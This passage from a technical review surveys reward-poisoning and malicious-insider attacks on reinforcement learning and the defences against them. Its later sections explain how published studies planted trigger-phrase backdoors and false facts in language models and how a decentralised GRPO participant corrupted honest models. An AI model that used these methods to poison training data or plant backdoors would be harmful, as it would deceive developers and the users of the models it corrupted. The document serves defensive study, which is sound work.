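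In the earlier example, an attacker turned true rewards of 1.0 for aisle 7 and 0.5 for aisle 5 into 0.7 and 0.8. Robot 3 sees only the altered figures, in which aisle 5 leads by exactly the margin of 0.1. The smallest change lowers one reward and raises the other by the same amount, so the true rewards must be 0.7 + c and 0.8 − c, where c is zero or more. If robot 3 takes aisle 7 with probability q, its true expected reward is

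q(0.7 + c) + (1 − q)(0.8 − c) = 0.8 − 0.1q + c(2q − 1)

If q is below ½, the last term is negative, and a large c could make the result arbitrarily bad. If q is ½ or more, the worst case is c = 0, which leaves 0.8 − 0.1q. This is highest at q = ½, so Robot 3 does best by tossing a coin. It then earns 0.75 on average whatever c is, compared with 0.5 if it trusted the log and 1.0 if it knew the truth.

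With more actions to choose from, the robot looks for those whose reward is exactly the margin below that of the apparent best, because an attacker that changes rewards as little as possible lowers a rival action's reward only that far. It then picks at random among these actions and the apparent best. This rule works when actions don't affect where the robot goes next. When they do, the robot finds its policy by solving a linear programme.

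Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy's true return is never below its return under the observed rewards. Where actions don't affect the next state, the defended policy loses at most about half of what the attacker's target policy would lose, plus a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. No defence can guarantee a loss much below half. Where actions strongly affect the next state, the defended policy may lose more than the target policy would. In a 2021 simulation of a four-state chain, the target policy scored −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34.

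The learner has to guess an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If it assumes that no attacker would use a margin above 0.2, and the attacker uses 0.3 and reports 0.6 and 0.9, the learner concludes that the rewards are genuine and takes aisle 5. The larger margin raises the attacker's cost only from 0.42 to 0.57. But a generous limit can make the learner toss a coin when 0.7 and 0.8 are the true rewards, which wastes 0.05 per trip on average.

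The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures change. An attacker that minimises the total absolute change might leave aisle 7 alone and raise aisle 5 from 0.5 to 1.1. Choosing between the aisles by coin toss still earns 0.75 on average, but the guarantee is now 1.05, the average of the two observed rewards. Random noise is also a problem because it breaks the exact ties that show which actions the attacker pushed down. In the 2021 tests, the defence did worse when noise was added after the attack, but still better than no defence.

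*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a model against attacks instead of relying on these assumptions. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it trains in many environments, each with its own adversary that corrupts the rewards. It then has to learn in a new environment whose rewards are also corrupted. In the 2025 experiments, it did better than the alternatives, including algorithms designed for corrupted rewards, across a range of attacks. The developer needs true rewards during training, and the training attacks have to resemble the real ones.

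Some environments may need less defending because their structure resists reward poisoning. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which linear MDPs (those whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features) are vulnerable to this attack and which resist it. A designer could use such a result to choose a safer setting before training starts.

### Checking the rewards themselves

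All of these methods accept the false rewards and try to limit the damage. An operator can also try to prevent or detect the falsification. A cryptographic signature on each scanner reading lets robot 3 reject a reward that somebody changed on the way from the dock. The signature doesn't help if the scanner itself misses the parcel, because the false reading then carries a valid signature.

For that, the operator needs a second source that the attacker cannot reach, such as customers' receipts. Banihashem and colleagues mention trusted data points among the defences used in supervised learning. A few such points help a lot against an attacker who shifts every reward, because a single comparison reveals the attack if the receipts show exactly what each trip should have paid.

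An attacker who concentrates on a few records is harder to catch. In the earlier log of 1,000 trips, the attacker falsified 10 of the 50 that took aisle 7 from one junction. Checking 50 trips at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time, while checking just 10 of the 50 trips behind that choice would miss them about 8% of the time. Checks are therefore most useful on choices that a few false records could reverse.

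### Trimming the extremes

The defender can counter false messages by comparing what different agents send. Suppose five robots estimate the reward for a manoeuvre and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9, where the 9 comes from an insider. The plain average is 2.6. A trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest values gives 1.03, compared with the honest robots' average of 1.0.

The insider would have got the same 1.03 by sending 1.1 or a million. Trimming leaves the insider some influence but keeps the result within the range of the honest values, so the insider gains nothing by sending a more extreme value.

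In their later 2021 paper, Figura and colleagues use a version of this rule for networks without a server. Each robot discards up to H values above its own and up to H below, where H is the number of Byzantine agents the team wants to withstand. The robot that holds 0.9 has no lower values to discard, so it drops only the 9 and gets 1.0.

Discarding messages has the same effect as cutting links, and a network with too few links can split into groups that don't learn from each other. In a ring, each robot hears from only two neighbours. If one neighbour's value is above its own and the other's is below, it discards both and learns from neither. Figura and colleagues therefore require the network to be *(2H + 1)-robust*, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group must contain a robot that hears from 2H + 1 or more robots outside its group. That robot can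 discard 2H messages and still use at least one from outside, so the two groups cannot settle on different values.

Five robots that all hear from one another meet this condition for H = 1. The smaller of any two groups has at most two members, so each of its members hears from at least three robots outside the group. A fully linked team needs nine robots to withstand two insiders.

### When parameters make sense only together

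A critic usually has many parameters, and trimming each one separately can produce a combination that no honest robot would have. Figura and colleagues give an example with two states, 0 and 1. Three honest robots earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They estimate the team's average reward as a base plus a slope times the state, so the correct base is 2 and the correct slope is −4.

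An insider kept sending a base of 5 and a slope of −10. With ordinary trimming, the robots' estimate for state 0 rose above 3, more than any honest robot earns there. One reason is that the insider's 5 is always the highest base, so trimming removes it and the lowest honest base, which pushes the resulting base upwards.

Figura and colleagues propose turning each neighbour's parameters into a single number before trimming. All the robots use the same features, so an honest update can move the parameters in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the robot's prediction error. A neighbour can calculate that error from the update.

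Suppose the robots agree on the right parameters, the learning rate is 0.05 and the state is 1. They all predict −2. Robot 1 earns −3, an error of −1, so it lowers both parameters by 0.05 and sends 1.95 and −4.05. Robot 2 adds the two changes to get −0.1, divides by 0.05 × 2, and recovers the error of −1. The same calculation on the insider's message gives an error of −30. The honest robots' errors are −1, 0 and 1. Robot 2, whose own error is 0, discards −30 and 1 and averages the rest to get −0.5. This is still 0.5 too low, but the insider can no longer distort the base and the slope separately.

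Figura and colleagues proved that the honest robots' estimates then agree and settle near the right values, and that the honest robots' policies settle near a local optimum if the insiders' behaviour eventually stops changing. These results cover linear estimates. Their simulations used a neural-network version, which applies the new method only to the last layer and trims the parameters of the other layers one at a time.

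### Choosing one whole submission

Another way to keep parameters together is to adopt a submission in full. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, have each agent choose the *medoid*, the submission with the smallest total distance to all the others. For the five estimates above, the totals are:

| Value | Total distance to the others |
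|---|---|
| 1.0 (sent twice) | 8.2 |
| 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 32 |

The medoid is therefore 1.0. A *soft medoid* is a weighted average of all the submissions, where each submission's weight falls exponentially with its total distance. At a moderate setting, the 9 gets almost no weight and the result is 1.004.

Bhowmick and colleagues proved that both rules keep an agent's parameters bounded, however extreme the false parameters are, as long as most of the agents it compares, including itself, are healthy. In their test network of eight agents, four had only one neighbour. If that neighbour is malicious, the agent has only two submissions to compare, its own and the neighbour's. Each is the same distance from the other, so the medoid rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

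Even a bounded error can be large. The proof lets the false parameters grow without limit, which makes them easy to discount, whereas a practical attacker would keep them closer to the honest values. In the 2022 simulations, the soft medoid earned the highest average reward both with and without an attack. But Bhowmick and colleagues had designed one of their two attacks for plain averaging and the other for the median, so the results do not show how well the medoid would work against an attack designed for it.

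### Filtering updates at a server

In federated learning, a trusted server can do the comparing. FedPG-BR, the rule that Fang and colleagues later attacked, comes from Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. Each agent runs the current policy several times and sends a gradient, the change to the policy that its runs support. The server then proceeds as follows:

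1. It finds the gradients that lie within a set distance of more than half of all the gradients.
2. It averages these and picks the one closest to the average as a reference point.
3. It discards every gradient farther than the set distance from the reference point, and averages the rest.
4. It refines the result with a few runs in its own copy of the environment.

The set distance depends on σ, the farthest that the gradient from one run can be from the true gradient. Averaging over more runs brings honest gradients closer together, so the server can set a shorter distance. With ten agents, the distance is about 0.96σ for 100 runs each and 0.11σ for 10,000. If this distance keeps too few agents, the server uses 2σ instead, which no honest gradient can exceed. With that distance, a false gradient that passes the filter is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

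The method works for any α below ½, but malicious agents make learning slower. Ignoring constants, the number of runs each agent needs is proportional to

1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)

where K is the number of agents. With 10 agents, 3 of them malicious, the two terms are both about 0.2. With 100 agents, 30 of them malicious, the first falls to 0.05 and the second stays at 0.2, so the honest agents gain little from the larger team.

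*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) improved on this. In its bound, the term for malicious agents also shrinks as the team grows, in proportion to 1/√K. The bound requires a limit only on the average size of the noise, not on its maximum.

They also removed the server, which would otherwise be a single point of failure. The agents filter one another's messages and then run an agreement procedure to keep their parameters close. Without a trusted server, the share of malicious agents has to be below a quarter instead of a half. Every agent must be able to reach every other, and attackers must not be able to change or delay messages between honest agents. The set of malicious agents may change in every round, so the method doesn't rely on an agent's reputation. It assumes that a hijacker cannot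 alter an agent's stored parameters, because the agent would pass on the false ones after becoming honest again.

In Fan and colleagues' 2021 tests, three of ten agents were malicious. They sent random numbers, acted at random or reversed their gradients. Without the filter, the team did worse than a single agent learning alone, but with it the team did about as well as ten honest agents. Attackers who knew the filter and worked together to stay within its limits lowered performance only slightly.

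But the later attacks by Fang and colleagues and in *When to Intervene?* did substantial damage under the same filter. A filter has to accept as much variation as honest agents produce, so an attacker can send false updates within that range in every round. A filter's success against its designers' own attack is therefore weak evidence that it works, and a proved limit on how far a false update can be from the truth is stronger evidence.

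### Separate groups and a vote

Fang and colleagues defended against their own attack by limiting how many policies one agent can affect. The system assigns agents to groups according to a scrambled version of their ID numbers, and each group trains its own policy. After training, each policy outputs an action, and the system chooses by majority vote. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the system takes the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the outputs.

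A malicious agent can corrupt only its own group. At worst, this moves one vote from the leading action to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. If all five groups would choose aisle 7 without an attack, two malicious agents can reduce the vote to 3–2 but cannot change the outcome. For continuous actions, the guarantee holds only if there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups. The possible error then depends on w, the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. With five groups, one malicious agent can move the combined action by at most 2.7w, and two by at most 6w.

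In the experiments, this method raised FedPG-BR's Cart Pole reward under their attack from 101.4 back to 500. The theorem does not explain this recovery, because with five groups it allows only two malicious agents, and 9 of the 30 agents were malicious. A robust rule such as FedPG-BR was also used within each group, and those rules must account for much of the recovery. The system remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

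To guarantee the vote against nine malicious agents, the system would need 19 groups that all agree. Thirty agents split into 19 groups would mostly learn alone or in pairs, losing most of the benefit of learning together.

### What honest disagreement costs

Now suppose that every robot reports its reward honestly. The manoeuvre gives four robots rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and gives the fifth a reward of 9. The true team average is 2.6, but the trimmed mean is still 1.03 and the medoid is still 1.0. If another manoeuvre gives every robot a reward of 2, a team using either estimate will choose it and receive 0.6 less per robot on average.

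Jordan and colleagues build this cost into their definition of a robust rule. The rule's expected squared error must be at most

C × α × (the average squared difference between two honest agents' values)

where C is a constant. If honest agents agree exactly, the error is zero whatever the attackers send. If their values spread out ten times as far, the permitted error is ten times as large. Figura and colleagues found the same pattern in their network. The honest robots' estimates settle in a region that grows with the differences between their rewards, and if all the honest robots receive the same reward, false messages cannot move the final estimates at all.

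Trimming therefore does little harm in a fleet whose members do the same job in similar places, but a lot in a team where one member has rare and important experience. It also does more harm if the designer overestimates the number of attackers. With five values and H = 2, trimming leaves only the median.

The drawback was minor in some tests. In a 2021 test by Figura and colleagues, robots with no attacker among them did almost equally well with and without trimming, even though each had its own target square. Fang and colleagues added a little random noise to each agent's rewards, so two agents could receive different rewards for the same action, and their grouped system still resisted every attack. Neither test included an honest agent as unusual as the robot that earns 9. Fan and colleagues say their method is limited by its assumption that all agents are alike.

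### Facing the other attacker

Suppose the competitor now changes the rewards for aisles 7 and 5 to 0.7 and 0.8 in every robot's log. All five robots then report that aisle 5 is better, so trimming, the medoid and the distance filter find no outlier, just as the median found none in the earlier example. If each robot were its own group, the vote would be 5–0 for aisle 5. By Fang and colleagues' theorem, two further malicious robots could not overturn this result, even though it is the one the attacker chose.

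The defences against false messages still help when an outsider can alter only a few robots' data. If the competitor alters robot 3's log alone, robot 3 sends unusual values, and the others can discard them as they would an insider's. The defences' success depends on how many robots' data the outsider can alter in the same direction, rather than on whether the attacker belongs to the team.

Defences against false rewards fail when the rewards are true but an insider sends a false number in the consensus step. In the earlier network of three robots, an insider used this method to raise the others' estimate of the team-average reward for a manoeuvre from 3 to 9. Robot 1 can check its own reward of 0 against a trusted record and find nothing wrong, because that reward is true.

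Robot 1 could apply Banihashem and colleagues' method to the team estimates instead. Suppose the alternative manoeuvre has a true average reward of 5, so the estimates are 9 and 5. If the robot assumes that an attacker's margin would be at most 0.2, it treats the gap of 4 as a sign that nobody has interfered and chooses the insider's manoeuvre. If it sets no limit on the margin, it splits its choices evenly and gets an average reward of 4. This is better than the 3 it would get from the insider's manoeuvre, but less than the 7 that the method is supposed to guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that the attacker looks for the smallest change, and the insider did not.

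Neither group of defences deals with an insider that blocks an aisle. Handling that attack requires training against malicious team-mates. Figura and colleagues' honest robots learn the best response they can find to the insiders' behaviour, but they do not stop it.

An operator defending against both attackers needs to check the rewards before each robot updates and filter the messages afterwards. The filter cannot replace the reward check, because if every robot has learned from false rewards, there may be no accurate messages to keep.

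In the table, no entry is an unqualified "works", because each defence depends on some limit on the attacker.

| Defence | Outsider alters a few robots' rewards | Outsider alters every robot's rewards alike | Insider sends false messages | Insider does harm through its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for all possible true rewards | Works if the attacker makes the smallest change and the limit on its margin is right | Works under the same conditions | Does not apply | Does not apply |
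| Checking rewards against a trusted record | Works if the checks include false records | Works if the attacker cannot reach the trusted record | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Training on altered rewards | Works if the practice attacks resemble the real one | Works under the same condition | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Corruption-robust algorithms | Limit the loss if total corruption is small | Limit the loss if total corruption is small | Does not apply | Does not apply if the insider misbehaves constantly |
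| Trimmed consensus | Works if at most H robots send false values and the network is (2H + 1)-robust | Does not apply | Works under the same conditions | Does not apply |
| Medoid | Keeps errors bounded if most of the agents compared are healthy | Does not apply | Keeps errors bounded under the same condition | Does not apply |
| Distance filter at a server | Works if fewer than half the agents are affected and all have similar environments | Does not apply | Works under the same conditions | Does not apply |
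| Separate groups and a vote | Works if the vote's lead is more than twice the number of affected agents | Does not apply | Works under the same condition | Does not apply |
| Training against malicious team-mates | Does not apply | Does not apply | Works if the practice attacks resemble the real one | Works under the same condition, at some cost when team-mates are honest |

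## Both threats in the training of language models

When a company trains a language model in its own data centre, an external attacker can supply false training data. Some projects instead let strangers contribute computing power, and any of these contributors could attack as an insider.

### How language models learn from rewards

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. A *completion* is one full answer, which usually receives a single reward at the end.

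Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then need a source of rewards. No program can reliably check whether an answer is polite or harmless, so for these qualities they ask human raters to choose the better of two answers. They use the choices to train a *reward model* r, a second network that scores answers, by minimising

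−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first answer with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If someone swaps the labels on this pair, the loss becomes 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

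PPO then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model π moves away from π₀, the model before this stage, and β sets its weight. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run tests on the code. Developers often use these checkable rewards with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of completions for the same prompt, the program gives each one a reward rᵢ, and each completion's *advantage* is

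Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

where μ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation. GRPO therefore needs no critic, because the group's mean replaces the critic's prediction. If one of four completions is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58 each. Training makes the tokens of the correct completion more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

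### Poisoned preferences

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an external poisoner who can corrupt more than one stage of a centrally run pipeline. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, but refuse them as usual otherwise. The researchers tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with harmful test requests that contained the trigger.

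The fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the attacker a success rate above 90% at that point. But after training on clean preferences, with either DPO or PPO, the rate fell to nearly zero. The attacker did better by also swapping the labels on some preference pairs. For the smallest model, trained with DPO, the results were:

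| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the 0.5% and 1% in the fourth row and treat the sum as equal to the 1.5% in the second. But the percentages are of different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The comparison therefore shows that a small amount of early poison can replace some of the later poison, but not that the two attackers altered the same amount of data.

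The interaction was stronger with PPO. Swapping 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model and poisoning the refusals each had almost no effect alone. Together they mostly succeeded on the larger models, but not on the smallest. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both datasets are harmless.

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the early backdoor without eliminating it, but one of their own results suggests otherwise. When they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned PPO stage, the later poison could not revive the backdoor. The two attacks reinforce each other only if they share a trigger. When two attackers used different trigger phrases, each phrase had its own effect, and the one planted later dominated when both appeared in a prompt.

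They argue that GRPO with checkable rewards is essentially immune to this kind of poisoning because the pipeline contains no external preference labels. The argument is sound for labels, but an attacker may still be able to alter the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the program that checks the answers.

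### Raters who vote maliciously

Some companies also train models on ordinary users' upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what one user could do with only prompts and votes. The user cannot write the answers in the training data, because the model writes all of them.

They first measured what an attacker with direct access to the data could achieve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of which contained false claims about things that do not exist. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general ability barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer watching such scores would not have noticed the attack.

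A user who could only write prompts and vote on responses could also implant false facts, invented financial news and insecure programming habits in a language model, using hundreds of interactions. The method worked with DPO and with another algorithm that learns from votes on single responses instead of pairs.

Such a user is a borderline case, like the rater who mislabels on purpose, because both are insiders who use a poisoner's methods. Hillel and colleagues describe the feedback as "malicious but protocol-compliant". Limiting votes per account would help only if one person could not open many accounts.

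A single user of a popular service would supply far less than 10% of its feedback, but a small share could be enough for an attack. Hillel and colleagues cite work by Souly and others that found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Rarity could also help the attacker. Few honest users ask about an obscure subject, so a few hundred votes could be most of the evidence about it. For the same reason, an attacker on pooled data does best to target the rarest combination of state and action.

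### Training on strangers' completions

Participants in decentralised GRPO need to exchange only text, which takes up far less space than a model's parameters. Each participant sends its completions to all the others. Everyone then scores the whole collection with the same checking program and updates their own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that one malicious participant can corrupt the honest models through the completions it shares, without altering anyone's rewards or parameters.

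In their main tests, one of four participants was malicious, so it supplied a quarter of the completions. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 iterations, each with 32 prompts and 12 completions per prompt. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and tried four attacks:

| What the attacker wants honest models to do | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant phrase to their reasoning | Mathematics | Almost 100% of completions within about 40 iterations |
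| Get one simple sum wrong | Mathematics | About 90% |
| Load a code library that the attacker may control | Programming | Just over 50% |
| Write needlessly long answers | Mathematics | Length more than doubles |

The library attack scored lowest partly because the models could often solve a problem without using any of the library's functions. The long answers do not reduce accuracy, but they make the finished model more expensive to run.

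Blagoev and colleagues also tested models with 3 billion parameters. Success rates exceeded 50% after 20 iterations, but most attacks took longer to work than on the smaller models. The attack that lengthens answers worked much better on the larger models, possibly because they are better at writing long chains of reasoning.

The number of attackers needed depends on how the participants divide the work. If everyone answers the same prompts, the phrase attack fails when the malicious share is very low. If participants choose their own prompts, the attacker supplies every completion for the prompts it picks. The false-sum attack lost little of its effect there as the malicious share fell.

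### Why the whole answer gets the credit

The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and in the required format. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token in the completion, including tokens unrelated to the answer.

Suppose 3 of the 12 completions for a prompt come from the malicious participant. All three reach the right answer but also contain an irrelevant sentence. Early in training, the honest models get 1 of their 9 completions right. The mean reward is then 4/12, and each correct completion has an advantage of 1.41. Three of the four correct completions contain the sentence, so training makes both the sentence and the mathematics more likely.

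Later, the honest models get 8 of 9 right. The advantage of a correct completion falls to 0.30, and only 3 of the 11 correct ones contain the sentence. The attack therefore weakens as the honest models improve, as Blagoev and colleagues also found. If all 12 completions were correct, every advantage would be zero and training would not reinforce the sentence.

The malicious completions do not have to be a majority. If a share p of a group consists of poisoned completions that earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined weight in the update:

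√(p(1 − p))

This is 0.5 when half the completions are poisoned and still 0.4 when a fifth are.

Every reward in these examples is accurate, so checking rewards against a trusted record would find no errors. Scoring each step would help only if the scores covered the part the attacker changed. Scoring every token correctly would solve the problem, but Blagoev and colleagues point out that this requires a model that already performs the task well.

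Keeping the answers secret from participants did not help either, since the attackers could usually work them out. The two attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tried under this restriction worked about as well as before.

### Checking the text

Blagoev and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model gave little protection against the phrase attack and slowed honest learning. They tried two strengths of the penalty, which discourages all new behaviour.

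They also rejected the idea of discarding completions with unusual rewards. Early in training, a model may solve a hard problem only once in many attempts, and it needs to learn from that success. Trimming has the same drawback in a team of robots when one honest member has unusual experience.

Their first defence checks the likelihood of each token. An honest participant runs the received text through its own model and rejects it if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This takes a single pass, which requires much less computation than generating the text again. The check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the malicious library but not the false sum, probably because the wrong digit was still among the 50 most likely tokens. It also accepted the overlong answers, which the shared model could plausibly have written.

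This defence works only if all participants have identical models. If the models differ, an honest completion from one may be improbable under another, and storing a copy of every participant's model would be impractical.

The second defence uses another language model to judge each completion and sets the reward to 0 if the judge rejects it. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the phrase and library attacks failed completely. The false-sum attack succeeded for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned the error. The judge did not stop the overlong answers, because they were correct and relevant.

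Blagoev and colleagues compared several judges on the two mathematics attacks and on good solutions from the original dataset:

| Judge | False sums accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Good solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

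The judge that caught the most attacks also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge missed many irrelevant phrases, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics. None of the attackers tried to evade a defence, so text designed to mislead a judge might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

The model being trained cannot simply be used to judge which answers are malicious. In the tests, it ended up accepting every answer, because training rewarded it for correct answers but not for spotting malicious ones.

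A limit on length would restrict the remaining attack, but it has to suit the task, because hard problems can need long answers. Recomputing completions exactly would be a more general defence. A language model picks tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a *seed*. If all participants have the same model and a known seed, and their hardware gives identical results down to the last bit, any of them can regenerate a completion and reject the submitted version if it differs. A participant who cannot choose the seed then has no choice about what to send. Blagoev and colleagues argue that this could be a perfect defence for identical models, but they did not build or test it.

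### What current projects verify

*INTELLECT-2*, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was an early large test of reinforcement learning with untrusted workers. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a system in which anyone could contribute a computer to write completions. The company kept the training itself on trusted machines, and trusted validators inspected the workers' submissions:

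| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| The worker commits to a compressed record of the model's internal activity, and a validator recomputes it | A worker that uses the wrong model or a cheaper version |
| Each completion must reach the length limit or end where the model had at least a 10% chance of stopping | A worker that stops early to save computing time |
| The probabilities of the chosen tokens must follow the usual pattern | Text that a smaller model wrote and the right model only processed |
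| A formula fixes which prompts each worker receives | A worker that picks easy or familiar problems |
| Reported rewards and advantages must lie within set limits | Implausible numbers |

Validators can check a completion up to 100 times faster than a worker can write it, and they inspect a random sample. The system rejects any submission that fails, penalises the worker and expels it from the pool.

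Most of these checks target workers who want credit for work they have not done, but some would also obstruct a poisoner. Fixed prompts, for example, prevent workers from choosing their own questions, which the false-sum attack required. But the check on stopping tests for answers that end too early, whereas Blagoev's attacker wants them to go on too long. The limits on rewards also do not establish that an answer deserved its reward, because both 0 and 1 are valid values.

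INTELLECT-2 did have some protection against overlong answers, though its length penalty was meant to let users control how long the model thinks. Jaghouar and colleagues gave each prompt a target length and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. A correct answer that is 2,000 tokens too long therefore gets a reward of 0.4 instead of 1. This is still more than a wrong answer of the right length gets, so the overlong answer could have a positive advantage in a group where most answers are wrong.

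*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a more recent platform with a similar division of labour. Anonymous workers write the completions, validators check them and one central trainer updates the model. In trials with 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both mathematics and programming. The validators compare a fingerprint of the model's internal activity for each token to check that workers used the current version. A matching fingerprint is evidence about which model processed the text, but it does not show that the text is harmless.

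Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips, using training software that the company also released. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company made this infrastructure generally available in May 2026 as a managed service, for which customers supply their own tasks and a way to score the results. An attacker's main way into this service may be the customer's data or scoring program, which would make the threat external again.

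Other decentralised projects have trained larger models, though not necessarily by reinforcement learning. 0G Labs (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that 70 contributors trained on the Bittensor network. It also describes its own 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, which it has begun retraining in public, and promises verification backed by secure hardware. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June the Pluralis project trained an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of chips, including some from gaming computers.

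In such projects, one machine may hold only some of a model's layers and pass its results to the next machine. Consecutive machines do different calculations, so a server cannot protect this chain by robustly averaging their messages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the signals passing through it and flags a worker whose signals differ too much from that average. SENTINEL bans a worker after five minor violations, or immediately after one extreme violation.

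The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained with as many as 176 workers. The detection method's F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were correct, was above 90%. The method needs a start-up period with only honest workers, and fewer than half the workers at any stage may be malicious. It caught damaging attacks more often than mild ones, which is reassuring if the attacker wants to disrupt training, but less so if a small change would achieve the attacker's goal.

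Outsiders may also want to verify the trainer. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer keeps a signed log of every update, and the system replays some updates at random. Random replay catches repeated cheating more easily than a single false update. If it covers 1% of updates, one false update has a 99% chance of going undetected, but the chance that 500 all go undetected is less than 1%. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19%. A valid log shows that the trainer used the data it declared, so a run on poisoned data would also pass if the trainer declared that data.

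### Which results from small agents carry over

The exact thresholds for reward poisoning do not apply to language models, because they depend on tables of states and actions or on linear functions, and a language model's state is the entire text so far. Nobody can therefore use them to calculate how many preference labels an attacker must swap. Figura and colleagues' proof that one insider can take control of a consensus network does not apply to decentralised GRPO either, because it assumes linear estimates and participants who average one another's parameters.

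The insider's power also differs between the two settings. In the consensus network, it could replace the team's objective with its own. In GRPO with checkable rewards, honest participants score every completion themselves, so the attacker's text gains influence only when it scores above the group's average. The attacker can therefore teach habits that don't affect the reward far more easily than habits that lower it. The false sum falls between these two kinds of habit, because a completion can contain the error and still end with the right answer. The honest models' accuracy dropped sharply when Blagoev and colleagues later tested them on questions that required the sum.

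Guarantees about regret have the same weakness for language models as for robots. An attacker who wanted robots to avoid aisle 7 could succeed with the robots losing almost no reward. A model that adds an irrelevant phrase to every correct answer loses no reward, so even a perfect guarantee about regret would not rule out the attack.

Robust averaging can be used in language model training only when participants exchange numbers. Some decentralised projects share gradients, but in systems that exchange written solutions, the solutions have no obvious median.

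Source labels may be more useful here than in a fleet of robots. Chen and colleagues' guarantees require honest agents to learn in identical environments, which is unlikely in real warehouses, but in GRPO, honest participants with the same model and prompts produce text from the same distribution. A server could therefore compare averages across participants, which might expose overlong answers that look acceptable one at a time. If honest answers average 300 tokens and typically vary by 100, the average of 10,000 answers should be within about 1 token of the true mean, so a participant whose answers are twice as long would stand out.

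Blagoev and colleagues did not test this check, and a patient attacker might evade it. The attacker could send answers only slightly longer than everyone else's, wait for the honest models to learn the new length, and repeat. Fang and colleagues' attacks on robust servers relied on a similar drift, with each round's deviation too small to reject.

Sun and Wang prove that good results cannot certify a team's security, and a similar problem arises with language models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so a developer who does not know the trigger can run many tests without seeing the backdoor behaviour. However, the proof concerns a different setting, and its planner cannot inspect robot 4 the way a developer can inspect a model's parameters and training data.

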